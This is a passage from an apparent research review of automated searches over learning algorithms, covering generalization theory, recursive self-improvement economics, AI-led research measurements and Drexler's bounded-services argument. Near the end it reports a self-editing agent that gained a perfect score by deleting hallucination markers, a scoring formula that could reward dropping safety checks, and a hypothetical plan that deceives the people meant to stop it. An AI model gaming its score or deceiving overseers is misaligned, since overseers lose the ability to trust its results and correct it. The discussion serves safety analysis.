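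Researchers disagree about whether enough variety in the training tasks permanently stops a network from returning to memorization. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the switch from memorizing to generalizing also occurs when the training tasks have structure, and doesn't depend on the tasks used for testing. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that above a critical amount of variety, a network never returns to memorizing. But in the regression experiments of *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), networks past the supposed threshold kept moving closer to the memorizing solution as training went on, in some settings faster than they approached the general one. These experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, so they don't show when a search for optimizers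 or agents would start to specialize. They are still a reason to check held-out tasks throughout a search, since the best learner for new tasks may appear before the end.

### What no free lunch rules out

The last step in the argument is that a learner that extracts information from data will also work on other problems. The adaptive rule does work across different curvatures, since with exact arithmetic it solves $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$ in two steps for any positive $h$. But it fails on the loss $|x|$, where the gradient is 1 at both $x=1$ and the trial point, so the estimate of $h$ is zero and the rule divides by zero. The search varied only the curvature of a quadratic loss, so it produced a rule that estimates curvature from data but is built for that one shape.

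Every learner has to make assumptions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning in terms of problems where every input has one of two labels. Averaged over all such problems, every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen inputs right. This is because, whatever labels a learner has seen, half of the problems consistent with them give the next input one label and half give it the other. Past examples therefore carry no information about new ones unless some problems are more likely than others.

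*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product, which in simplified form is

$$\text{performance} = \sum_f a(f)\,p(f)$$

where $p(f)$ is the probability of meeting problem $f$ and $a(f)$ is how well the learner suits it. A learner does well when it suits the problems that are likely to come up. An outer loop cannot escape this by comparing learners on held-out data, because a procedure that picks learners in this way is itself a learner. Any preference for it also rests on an assumption about which problems are likely.

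Although the theorem rules out a learner that beats all others on every possible set of problems, it allows one that works on nearly everything people care about, because almost all the problems it averages over are random lists of labels with no pattern. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue that a preference for simple explanations is enough to succeed on all structured problems, meaning those with a description shorter than a full list of their answers. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* adds that real problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks are already suited to that structure.

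A search over learning algorithms can find a broadly useful learner if the tasks it searches on share structure with the tasks people will later use the learner for. For example, if a rule found in grid worlds also works on Atari games, the same way of handling delayed rewards probably helps in both. That result gives less reason to expect the rule to work on tasks that lack this shared structure.

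### How many tasks does a search need?

Baxter, in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000, posted online in 2011), proved how many tasks are enough for a search to find something that transfers to new tasks. He describes a learner by its hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$, the set of functions it can choose from when it learns a task. The learner's bias is its restriction to this set. A small space makes learning fast but works only if it contains a good function for the task. The outer loop searches a family of such spaces for one that suits many tasks.

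Let $\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal{H})$ be the error of the best function in $\mathcal{H}$ on a task, averaged over the distribution $Q$ from which the tasks come. Let $\hat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal{H})$ be the same average measured on the data from the search. Baxter's theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every space in the family satisfies

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal{H}) \le \hat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon$$

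if the number of tasks $n$ is at least

$$n \ge \max\left\{\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{8\,C(\varepsilon/32)}{\delta},\;\; \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

and each task has enough examples, by a similar formula. The capacity $C(\varepsilon/32)$ measures the size of the family. It is roughly the number of spaces needed so that every space in the family performs within $\varepsilon/32$ of one of them.

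The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The outer loop draws its tasks independently from $Q$, and later tasks come from $Q$ too.
- The error on any example lies between 0 and 1.
- The capacity of the family is finite.

There is also a mild technical condition that almost any practical family meets.

Suppose the family contains 1,000 spaces, so its capacity is at most 1,000, and the search should be accurate to within 0.1 with 95% probability. The formula then gives about 307,000 tasks. With a million spaces, it gives only about 484,000, because the number of tasks depends on capacity only through its logarithm. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of tasks by four.

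No search described here used anywhere near that many separate environments. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives a number that is always enough but may be more than necessary. When the outer loop learns a shared set of neural network features with $W$ weights, the number of tasks in Baxter's bound grows in proportion to $W$. This fits the pattern that searches over fewer numbers can work with fewer tasks, as with Celo2's small network, although the theorem doesn't cover optimizers.

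Sharing a bias also reduces the data each task needs. If a new task needs only $k$ further weights on top of the shared features, the required number of examples per task grows like $k + W/n$. With many tasks, the $W/n$ term, which comes from learning the features, almost disappears. Baxter mentions an experiment that learned a similarity measure from 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 others.

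A learner with a low average error can still fail badly on some tasks. If the bound on average error is 0.1, up to 20% of tasks could have an error of 0.5 or more. And if no space in the family suits the tasks, training on more of them won't help. Baxter calls the choice of family the "hyper-bias", and people still have to supply it. In a search over learners, it corresponds to the search space, such as DiscoRL's five outputs.

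The assumption about $Q$ is the most restrictive. The theorem covers new handwritten characters after a search over other characters, but it gives no guarantee for a language model after a search over tiny images, or for NetHack after a search over Atari games. That kind of transfer needs experimental evidence.

### Generating discovery tasks

If a search needs many tasks, people can try to generate them. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, a program that generates tasks for agents that design machine learning algorithms. Each task gives the agent a codebase with some parts missing or open to change. In one example, the agent has to write the loss function and network for a reinforcement learning system, and can run experiments on a simulated robot called Ant and the Atari game *Freeway*. DiscoGen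 then tests the finished algorithm on two tasks the agent didn't know about, another robot task and the survival game *Craftax*.

For an area of machine learning with $m$ replaceable parts, $d$ datasets and $b$ versions of the code, the number of possible tasks is

$$N = 2\cdot 3\cdot b\cdot(2^m-1)\cdot(3^d-2^{d+1}+1)$$

The factors 2 and 3 are the numbers of ways to start a task and to score it. At least one of the $m$ parts must be open to change, which gives $2^m-1$ choices. Each dataset can be used for experiments, for the final test or not at all, and the last bracket excludes assignments that leave no dataset for experiments or none for the test. For example, predicting greenhouse gas levels has two parts, four datasets and one version, which gives $6\times3\times50$, or 900 tasks.

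The 14 areas contain about 99 billion tasks in total. This number greatly overstates the variety, because multi-agent reinforcement learning accounts for 98% of it, and many tasks differ only in which datasets they use. The median area has about 60,000 tasks. Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend choosing an area first and then a task within it. They do find real differences between tasks. Agents' rankings on different tasks had an average correlation of about 0.4, so an agent that did well on one task often did worse on another.

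They used DiscoGen to test whether a search over more tasks produces a better discovery agent. The agent ran on the model DeepSeek-V3.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote its prompt 30 times in response to its results. In one search, all 30 rewrites used the same task, and in others they used 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The researchers then compared the four final prompts on a separate set of tasks. The table shows Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a higher number means more wins, with 95% confidence intervals:

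| Different tasks used | Areas used in the search | Held-out areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 (940–990) | 983 (954–1011) |
| 5 | 978 (955–1002) | 994 (966–1022) |
| 10 | 991 (967–1014) | 1000 (973–1028) |
| 30 | 1067 (1042–1093) | 1024 (995–1052) |

In the areas used in the search, going from 1 to 30 tasks produces a clear gain, equivalent to winning about 64% of direct comparisons. In held-out areas, the gain is equivalent to winning about 56%, and the intervals overlap. The held-out ratings rise at every step, but four ratings in random order would do so one time in 24. The intervals come from resampling the test results, so they don't measure how much the outcome would change if someone repeated the prompt search.

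These ratings come from datasets that the agent never saw while designing its algorithms. On the datasets it could experiment with, the ratings in the same areas did not rise steadily (955, 1063, 935 and 1047). A test on those datasets alone would have made 5 tasks look better than 30. The prompts also focused on details of the tasks when there were few of them, but gave more general advice about research and machine learning when there were 30.

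DiscoGen also shows that a common cause of failure in agent-written algorithms was code that worked only on the datasets available for experiments, for example because it assumed a fixed input size. On DiscoGen's standard set of test tasks, none of the three agents matched the existing human-written code, and they fell further behind on the unseen datasets.

### Where each family gets its breadth

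Varied tasks are one source of breadth. Another is an interface that hides details of the task, so the learner can't come to depend on them. A search can also improve a general skill, such as editing code, that many tasks require. Finally, an agent may contain a frozen model that was already broad before the search began. The families of learners depend on these sources to different degrees:

| Learner | Scored range | Usable range | Main sources of breadth |
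|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer | Small training runs | Any neural network | Interface, varied tasks |
| Reinforcement learning rule | Toy environments or games | Environments with a fixed list of actions | Interface, varied tasks |
| Merged model | One set of questions | Any text task | The source models |
| Coding agent | Software tasks | Any job for a model with tools | Frozen model, coding skill |
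| Meta agent | Paper review or robotics | Any agent written as code | Frozen model, general methods of improvement |

For optimizers, the design of the network's inputs and output seems to matter most. Celo2 rescales both, and Moudgil and colleagues argue that this forces the network to learn a rule that doesn't depend on the task. An optimizer trained on tiny images can then treat a language model's gradients much like those it saw in training.

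The interface also leaves part of the adaptation to people. In most of their tests, Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates for both Celo2 and AdamW and kept the best for each. In the three-curve example, the rule would set the direction and a person would find the right step size by trial and error. VeLO had to set both, which is harder, and its failures on large models are consistent with that added difficulty.

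Task variety helps as well. *Celo* (2025), which describes Celo2's predecessor, lists random changes to the training tasks and a simple design among the reasons its optimizer transfers. Randomly changing the tasks adds variety without requiring new datasets.

For reinforcement learning rules, there is more direct evidence that varied training environments help. Learned Policy Gradient reached human level on more Atari games as its designers added toy training environments and kept the interface unchanged. Kirsch and colleagues include it among the methods that become more general by hiding information from the learning rule. A rule that never receives the screen can't memorize what a maze looks like. The Atari experiment doesn't show how much the interface contributed, because every version used the same one.

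A merged model is broad because the models it combines had already learned language, maths and general knowledge. The search adjusts only a few numbers, which leaves little room to memorize questions, so the Japanese maths merge could also improve on a general language test.

Coding agents also start with a broad model. A scaffold from a search on Python projects helped with tasks in other programming languages because the frozen model already knew those languages, and better tools for viewing and editing files are useful in all of them. A few code changes can therefore have wide effects. Changes that only work around one model's weaknesses transfer less well, which may be why the scaffold from the Polyglot search did too.

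A broad model is only part of the explanation. In the maths-grading test, the transferred meta agents did far better than the original with the same frozen models, so the difference must come from the code that the search changed. That code still needs a capable model, since the Self-Taught Optimizer improved itself with GPT-4 but not with weaker models.

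## How much of the self-improvement cycle do these methods close?

In a self-improvement cycle, a better learner has to help produce its successor, which even a broadly useful learner may not do. Producing a successor involves six parts: the learner itself, such as an optimizer or a scaffold; the model weights it trains or uses; the procedure that searches for better learners; the tasks used to test them; the score used to compare them; and the hardware that everything runs on.

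In the table below, "search" means the search, or the learner it found, changes the part. "Some" means it changes only a piece of the part, and "people" means people still supply the part. The last row is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that looks for better programs.

| Method | Model weights | Learner | Searching procedure | Tasks | Score | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizers | Search | Search | Some | People | People | People |
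| Reinforcement learning rules | Search | Search | People | People | People | People |
| Model merging | Search | People | People | People | People | People |
| Self-editing coding agents | People | Search | Some | People | People | People |
| Hyperagents | People | Search | Some | People | People | People |
| AlphaEvolve | People | Some | People | People | People | Some |

People supply the tasks and the score in every row. This includes Gaspard's random games, because he wrote both the generator and the test that decided which games to keep. In the row for learned optimizers, the "some" under the searching procedure refers only to the experiment in which optimizers trained one another.

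No method in the table changes both a language model's weights and the scaffold around it. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as a slower but more stable way to store gains over the long term. An agent that edits only its scaffold will eventually reach the limits of its frozen model, and then it can't improve further until people train a new one.

A search may change part of the cycle and still contribute very little to the next round. The strength of the cycle depends on how much of each gain carries over into the next round.

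### When gains return as further gains

Suppose an improvement is worth 1 unit, and a fraction $f$ of every gain returns as a further gain in the next round. The first unit brings $f$ units, those bring $f^2$, and so on. For $f$ below 1, the total is

$$1 + f + f^2 + f^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

| Fraction returned, $f$ | Total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

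With $f=0.5$, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, so the total approaches twice the first gain. With $f=1$, the gain is the same in every round, and with $f>1$ it grows each round.

In practice, people also keep adding improvements. If they add 1 unit per round and $f=0.5$, progress per round is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it levels off at 2, twice the pace without feedback. A faster pace is therefore weak evidence that $f$ has reached 1. Stronger evidence would be a pace that keeps rising while the number of researchers and the amount of hardware stay the same.

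The series also leaves out time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting gain in research productivity. If each round requires training a new model and takes six months, improvement is slow even when $f$ is high. In the same model, the loop can be strong with many people still in it, provided they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently.

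$f$ can also change over time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that better performance on general tasks may not help with the research activities that limit the pace of development, and that more research output may not produce better systems. If either link weakens as the easy improvements run out, $f$ can start above 1 and then fall below it, producing only a temporary burst of progress.

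None of the experiments on learners measured $f$. Hyperagents showed no significant sign of compounding. The optimizers that trained one another improved faster over time, but that experiment did not include a controlled comparison of early and late trainers.

### Returns to research effort

Economists ask a similar question about AI development as a whole. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Its main variable is algorithmic efficiency, $A$. If new methods reach the same capability with a third of the training compute, $A$ has tripled.

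Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI could offset this by supplying some of the effort itself, and the acceleration sustains itself if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\;\times\;\varepsilon_{R,C}\;\times\;\varepsilon_{C,A}\;>\;1$$

The first factor is the return to research effort, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The second, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. The third, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. Their product plays the same role as $f$. It measures how much a gain in efficiency, by raising capability and then research effort, leads to further gains in efficiency.

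Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the first factor 1. The third factor is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. The condition then requires each additional ECI point to raise research effort by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

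To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies had not clearly shown then that AI sped up engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude. Spread over 16 points, a factor of four is about 9% per point, since $1.09^{16}$ is roughly 4. This gives an $f$ of about $0.09 \times 6.5$, or 0.59, enough to multiply a lasting increase in outside research effort by about 2.4 in the long run. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be strengthening.

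Cunningham and colleagues think the self-reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only about 2% to 4% per point.

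Other uncertainties could push the estimate up. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and the return has probably been rising. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be about 19% per point, above the threshold.

The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of this rate. Keeping growth in research effort at threefold a year, these estimates give the following thresholds:

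| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research effort | Required gain in research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate of past progress, a 9% return would be enough. The conclusion that feedback is too weak therefore depends partly on an uncertain measurement. It gets more support from the limits on what research labour can achieve without more computing power.

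### Limits from experiment compute

A researcher who designs experiments four times as fast still has to run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product. By another estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models.

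A simple formula shows what this could mean. Suppose research effort depends on labour $L$ and experiment compute $E$ in proportion to those costs:

$$R = L^{1/3}\,E^{2/3}$$

If AI makes labour four times as productive and compute stays fixed, research effort rises by a factor of $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.6. The rise is 3% per ECI point instead of 9%, and $f$ falls to about 0.19. The formula also assumes that labour can partly replace compute, for instance through more careful choice of experiments. If every advance instead needs a fixed amount of both, extra labour adds nothing once compute runs short. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive.

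Searches over learners are also limited by the cost of testing candidates. A better meta agent may propose better changes, but testing one agent on 60 tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine still costs about $350. The meta agent can save money only by finding a good agent in fewer tests or a cheaper way to screen candidates.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the effect of AI on research effort, based on how much a company spends on running AI models as researchers. Their formula is $\varepsilon_{R,C} = \gamma S_K$, where $S_K$ is the share of research spending that goes to running the models and $\gamma$ is roughly the proportional increase in copies of the current model that would be worth as much as a one-point gain in ECI. Older estimates put $\gamma$ between 0.15 and 0.3, or roughly 15% to 30% more copies per point. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have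 to spend about half of its research budget on running models if $\gamma$ is 0.3, and all of it if $\gamma$ is 0.15.

Companies don't publish this share, but it may be growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share may have been tiny. This self-reported figure shows that OpenAI considers the agents worth running, but it doesn't measure how much research they produce.

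Better algorithms may need more training compute as well. To illustrate an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues use the formula

$$C = \min(A, T)\times T$$

where $T$ is training compute. If $T$ is 100 and $A$ rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ further to 200 adds nothing until $T$ grows too. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp limit, but there is evidence that past progress has favoured large training runs, so an algorithm's full value may appear only with more hardware.

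The leading companies' supply of hardware may also grow more slowly in future. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Their compute can still grow faster than the world's total if they take a larger share of it. Once they hold most of it, their growth will depend more directly on how fast manufacturers produce chips.

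Companies can also use income from better AI to buy more compute and data. The calculation above doesn't include this feedback loop, which could raise the overall feedback, although building chips and data centres takes longer than changing code.

### AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini

AlphaEvolve is the best-documented case in which an automated search improved the development of the model family it runs on. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which versions to build on. Most of its known successes solve single problems rather than produce new learning algorithms, but some make training faster or cheaper.

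Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini's architecture. This made the kernel, the code that performs the multiplication, 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. Google Cloud reports that a program AlphaEvolve found for scheduling data centre tasks continuously recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's global computing resources. All these figures come from Google.

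Speeding up one component can have a small effect on the whole system. Making the kernel 23% faster cut its running time by about 19% but total training time by only 1%, so the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of training time. Even if it took no time at all, training would be only about 5% shorter. Cunningham and colleagues describe such cases as low ceilings: a kernel that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed.

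By their conversion, a 1% efficiency gain equals about 0.065 ECI points, so about 15 such gains would match the one-point difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. To estimate $f$ from the 1% gain, one would also need to know how much the shorter training time improved the next version of Gemini, and how much better AlphaEvolve became as a result. Google has not published either figure.

Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) describes wider use of the system but gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. AlphaEvolve now regularly helps optimize the design of Google's TPUs, and one of its circuit designs is part of the next generation. It also took only two days to find better cache replacement policies, the rules for deciding which stored data to discard, while similar work had previously taken people months.

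The hardware result could extend the cycle to chip design, because future Gemini models may run on chips that an earlier Gemini helped design. But AlphaEvolve changed only part of a chip, and the reports give no figures for how much faster or cheaper the chip became. People also choose which problems AlphaEvolve works on and how to score its answers.

The gains can be larger elsewhere. According to the same update, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models and improve the model's quality. Gemini's code had probably already received far more expert attention than Klarna's, which would leave less room for improvement. If so, an outside company's first results are weak evidence of how much further the same search could speed up a leading AI laboratory.

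Discovered learners have also been used in commercial products. Google's advertising system, for example, has used Lion to train a model that predicts clicks. But a better click predictor doesn't help anyone search for the next optimizer, so this use of Lion closes no part of the cycle.

### How much research does AI lead?

AlphaEvolve improves separate components. Companies also use general coding agents throughout their research, and in September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

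According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, describes how Anthropic calculated the index. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July staff records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. The 26% figure is therefore Anthropic's measurement of its own work, based on its own model's ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and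 the lack of a standard method.

Even if the ratings are accurate, a share of tasks is different from a share of progress. Choosing a research direction may matter more than a hundred routine jobs. The effect on speed also depends on what AI doesn't do. Amdahl's law states that if a fraction $p$ of a process becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only about 1.35 times as fast ($1/0.74$). The real effect could be larger because AI also helps with most of the remaining work.

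Anthropic has run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. By Anthropic's count, each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't necessarily mean eight times as much progress.

*My picture of the present in AI* gives a much lower estimate of the overall effect. It estimates a speed-up of 1.6 times for engineering work and about 1.15 times for AI progress as a whole. By Amdahl's law, these figures would be consistent if engineering made up about 35% of the process. The estimates are informal, but they show how a large gain in coding could have a small effect on research.

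Results on tests of research skill are mixed. In Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of AI companies' reports on their latest models, AI generally outperforms people who spend 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem. The models had low pass rates on complex debugging problems. Automated search is easier on problems with a clear score, but much of research has no such score.

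Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, though a high rating doesn't show that an idea will work. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, draws on four autonomous research attempts and reports weaknesses in both research taste and execution.

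### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from METR, an outside evaluator that examined Anthropic's internal data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its staff, from August to October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

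METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, though other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Most of the effect comes from AI helping researchers. On its own, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

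These figures allow a rough check on $f$. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. In the feedback series, a pace that settles at 1.8 implies an $f$ of about 0.44. The same calculation gives about 0.19 for METR's lower figure and 0.62 for its higher one. All three are below 1, but the calculation assumes that the pace has settled and that earlier feedback was negligible. If progress is still speeding up, $f$ could be higher.

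The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help find better algorithms from the broader ones that matter for most economic work. Progress in the narrow abilities can accelerate without a similar acceleration in the broader ones, for example if training data for the broader ones is scarce. The searches over learners would make this gap more likely, since nearly all of them rely on tasks that can be scored automatically.

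Anthropic found that its pace of progress had not undergone a sustained doubling, and METR's range is too wide to show whether it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but says those models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

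Other researchers can't check most of the reasoning behind this assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about what it meant.

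## Can a search over learners be kept within its task?

In every search described so far, people still supply the tasks and the score, and nearly always the budget and hardware. These choices might keep a search within limits even if its candidates become very capable. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) made the best-known case that they can. He argued against a common picture of advanced AI in which a single agent rewrites itself until it far exceeds human abilities.

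### Development as a set of services

Drexler describes AI development as a set of loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, none of which requires an expert in everything. AI can take over these tasks one after another. Each advance makes later tasks easier, so the technology as a whole improves recursively although no single system improves itself. One of his early examples is a search for better gradient-descent algorithms, and he notes that people still had to define the search space.

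Drexler calls the systems that do this work services. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that performs a particular task with limits on its results, resources and time. Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is still narrow, since each job starts with one text and ends with another.

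On this view, AI development could produce a general agent that modifies itself, but doesn't need one. Drexler also expects separate development to work better. A thousand self-driving cars can collect in one day the experience that one car would need almost three years to gain, and a central team can use that experience to train a new version and test it before release.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) partly fits this model. One language model diagnoses failures, the agent edits code, and a fixed program runs the tests and stores the results. But the code the agent edits is its own, which Drexler thought would add difficulty with no compensating advantage. The evidence for his view is mixed. Self-editing accounted for only about a third of the DGM's gain on SWE-bench, and hyperagents did not significantly beat a DGM that people had customized by hand. Separate development could therefore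 have achieved much of the same result, but only with more human work.

### Strong optimization of a narrow task

People often assume that stronger optimization makes an AI system more capable in general and so more dangerous. Drexler argues that for a bounded task it does the reverse. Engineers who optimize a car for racing end up with one that can't carry a busload of passengers. In simplified form, his argument is that developers should choose the design $x$ that maximizes

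$$J(x) = V(x) - \lambda\, C(x) - \mu\, H(x)$$

where $V$ is the design's value on the task, $C$ is the computing resources it uses, and $H$ measures unintended effects that matter to people. The developers set the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$. An ability that uses resources but doesn't help with the task lowers $J$. A weak search might leave such an ability in place, while a strong one would remove it.

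Designing a system for a bounded task, on given hardware and within a short time, "is itself a bounded task", and so is designing a system to do that design work. So adding levels of search doesn't by itself make the project open-ended.

This argument requires a task with limits in space, time and scope, and a score that penalizes resource use and side effects. Few searches over learners have such a score. The DGM's score counts only solved tasks. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's score penalizes spending and time, but this can also penalize caution. Under its formula, spending $4 less on a problem raises the score as much as improving the benchmark result by 0.2, so a version could score higher by dropping safety checks that the benchmark doesn't reward.

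Optimization removes abilities that don't help with the task, but a general ability to learn does help when the tasks are varied, so a search over learners keeps it. Drexler responds that a learner can be general and still lack the knowledge, skills and goals that would make it dangerous. DiscoRL's update rule is close to such a learner, since it is small and contains no facts about the world. A coding agent is very different, because its frozen model had broad knowledge before the search began.

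### The main replies

Drexler points out that a trained reinforcement learning system can run without learning anything more, so developers can test exactly what they release. Shah objects that the worrying systems are those that learn or plan while in use, for example by using an external memory. This objection applies to searches over learners, because learners are meant to change their behaviour in response to new experience. Disco103 carries a memory from one update to the next, and some hyperagents left notes for later generations. Tests can show how a learner behaves on the test tasks, but not what it will produce from every other kind of experience.

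Shah also expects a single system trained end to end to outperform a collection of services at most tasks, once people can build such a system. In *Comments on CAIS* (comprehensive AI services, Drexler's name for the full collection), Richard Ngo (2019) similarly objects that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his commentary, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he doubts that separate services could share such a job. He also argues that if many services need the same mental abilities, it is more efficient to combine them in one system, preferably one that picks up new tasks quickly without retraining. He therefore thinks that meta-learning "doesn't fit naturally into CAIS".

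Today's coding agents support both sides to some extent. As Shah and Ngo would have predicted, they rely on general language models for work that Drexler might have divided among specialized systems. But people still build those models into systems of separate programs whose inputs and outputs people can inspect.

Another reply is that a bounded service can still produce a dangerous plan. In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai imagined asking a planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service might finish on time and within budget, yet its plan could involve human extinction, or deceiving the people who would try to stop it. Shah agreed that he had been wrong to suggest a bounded service ruled this out. The dangerous subgoals would be in the plan rather than the service. He thought that would be easier to deal with, since people could inspect the plan or ask for a sensible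 reading of their request, though he couldn't fully explain why. Dai was thinking of someone who skips the inspection to save time.

This problem is more acute for a discovered learner than for a plan, because a plan serves one goal, while people can use an update rule for any goal they can express as a reward. People can also go on training agents with Disco103 for years, although the search that found it ended after 60 hours. The search and the rule it produces therefore have to be limited separately, and most of the available limits work much better on the search.

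### The outer score

The outer score determines which candidates the search favours, but it can't ensure that candidates raise their scores in the way people intended.

Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem in a small safety experiment, when they used the DGM to look for remedies for hallucination, in which a language model presents something false as fact. The score relied on markers that helped reveal hallucinations. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers, which left the hallucinations in place but undetected.

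*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour from many areas of machine learning, including 16 newly documented accounts from the scientists involved. Some are useful discoveries. Among the failures, the paper distinguishes systems that meet the literal terms of a task without doing what people wanted from systems that break the intended limits of their training environment. The DGM agent arguably did both. The cases were chosen because they were striking, so the collection shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

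A longer search is more likely to find a rare exploit. Suppose one in every 100 modifications games the score, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

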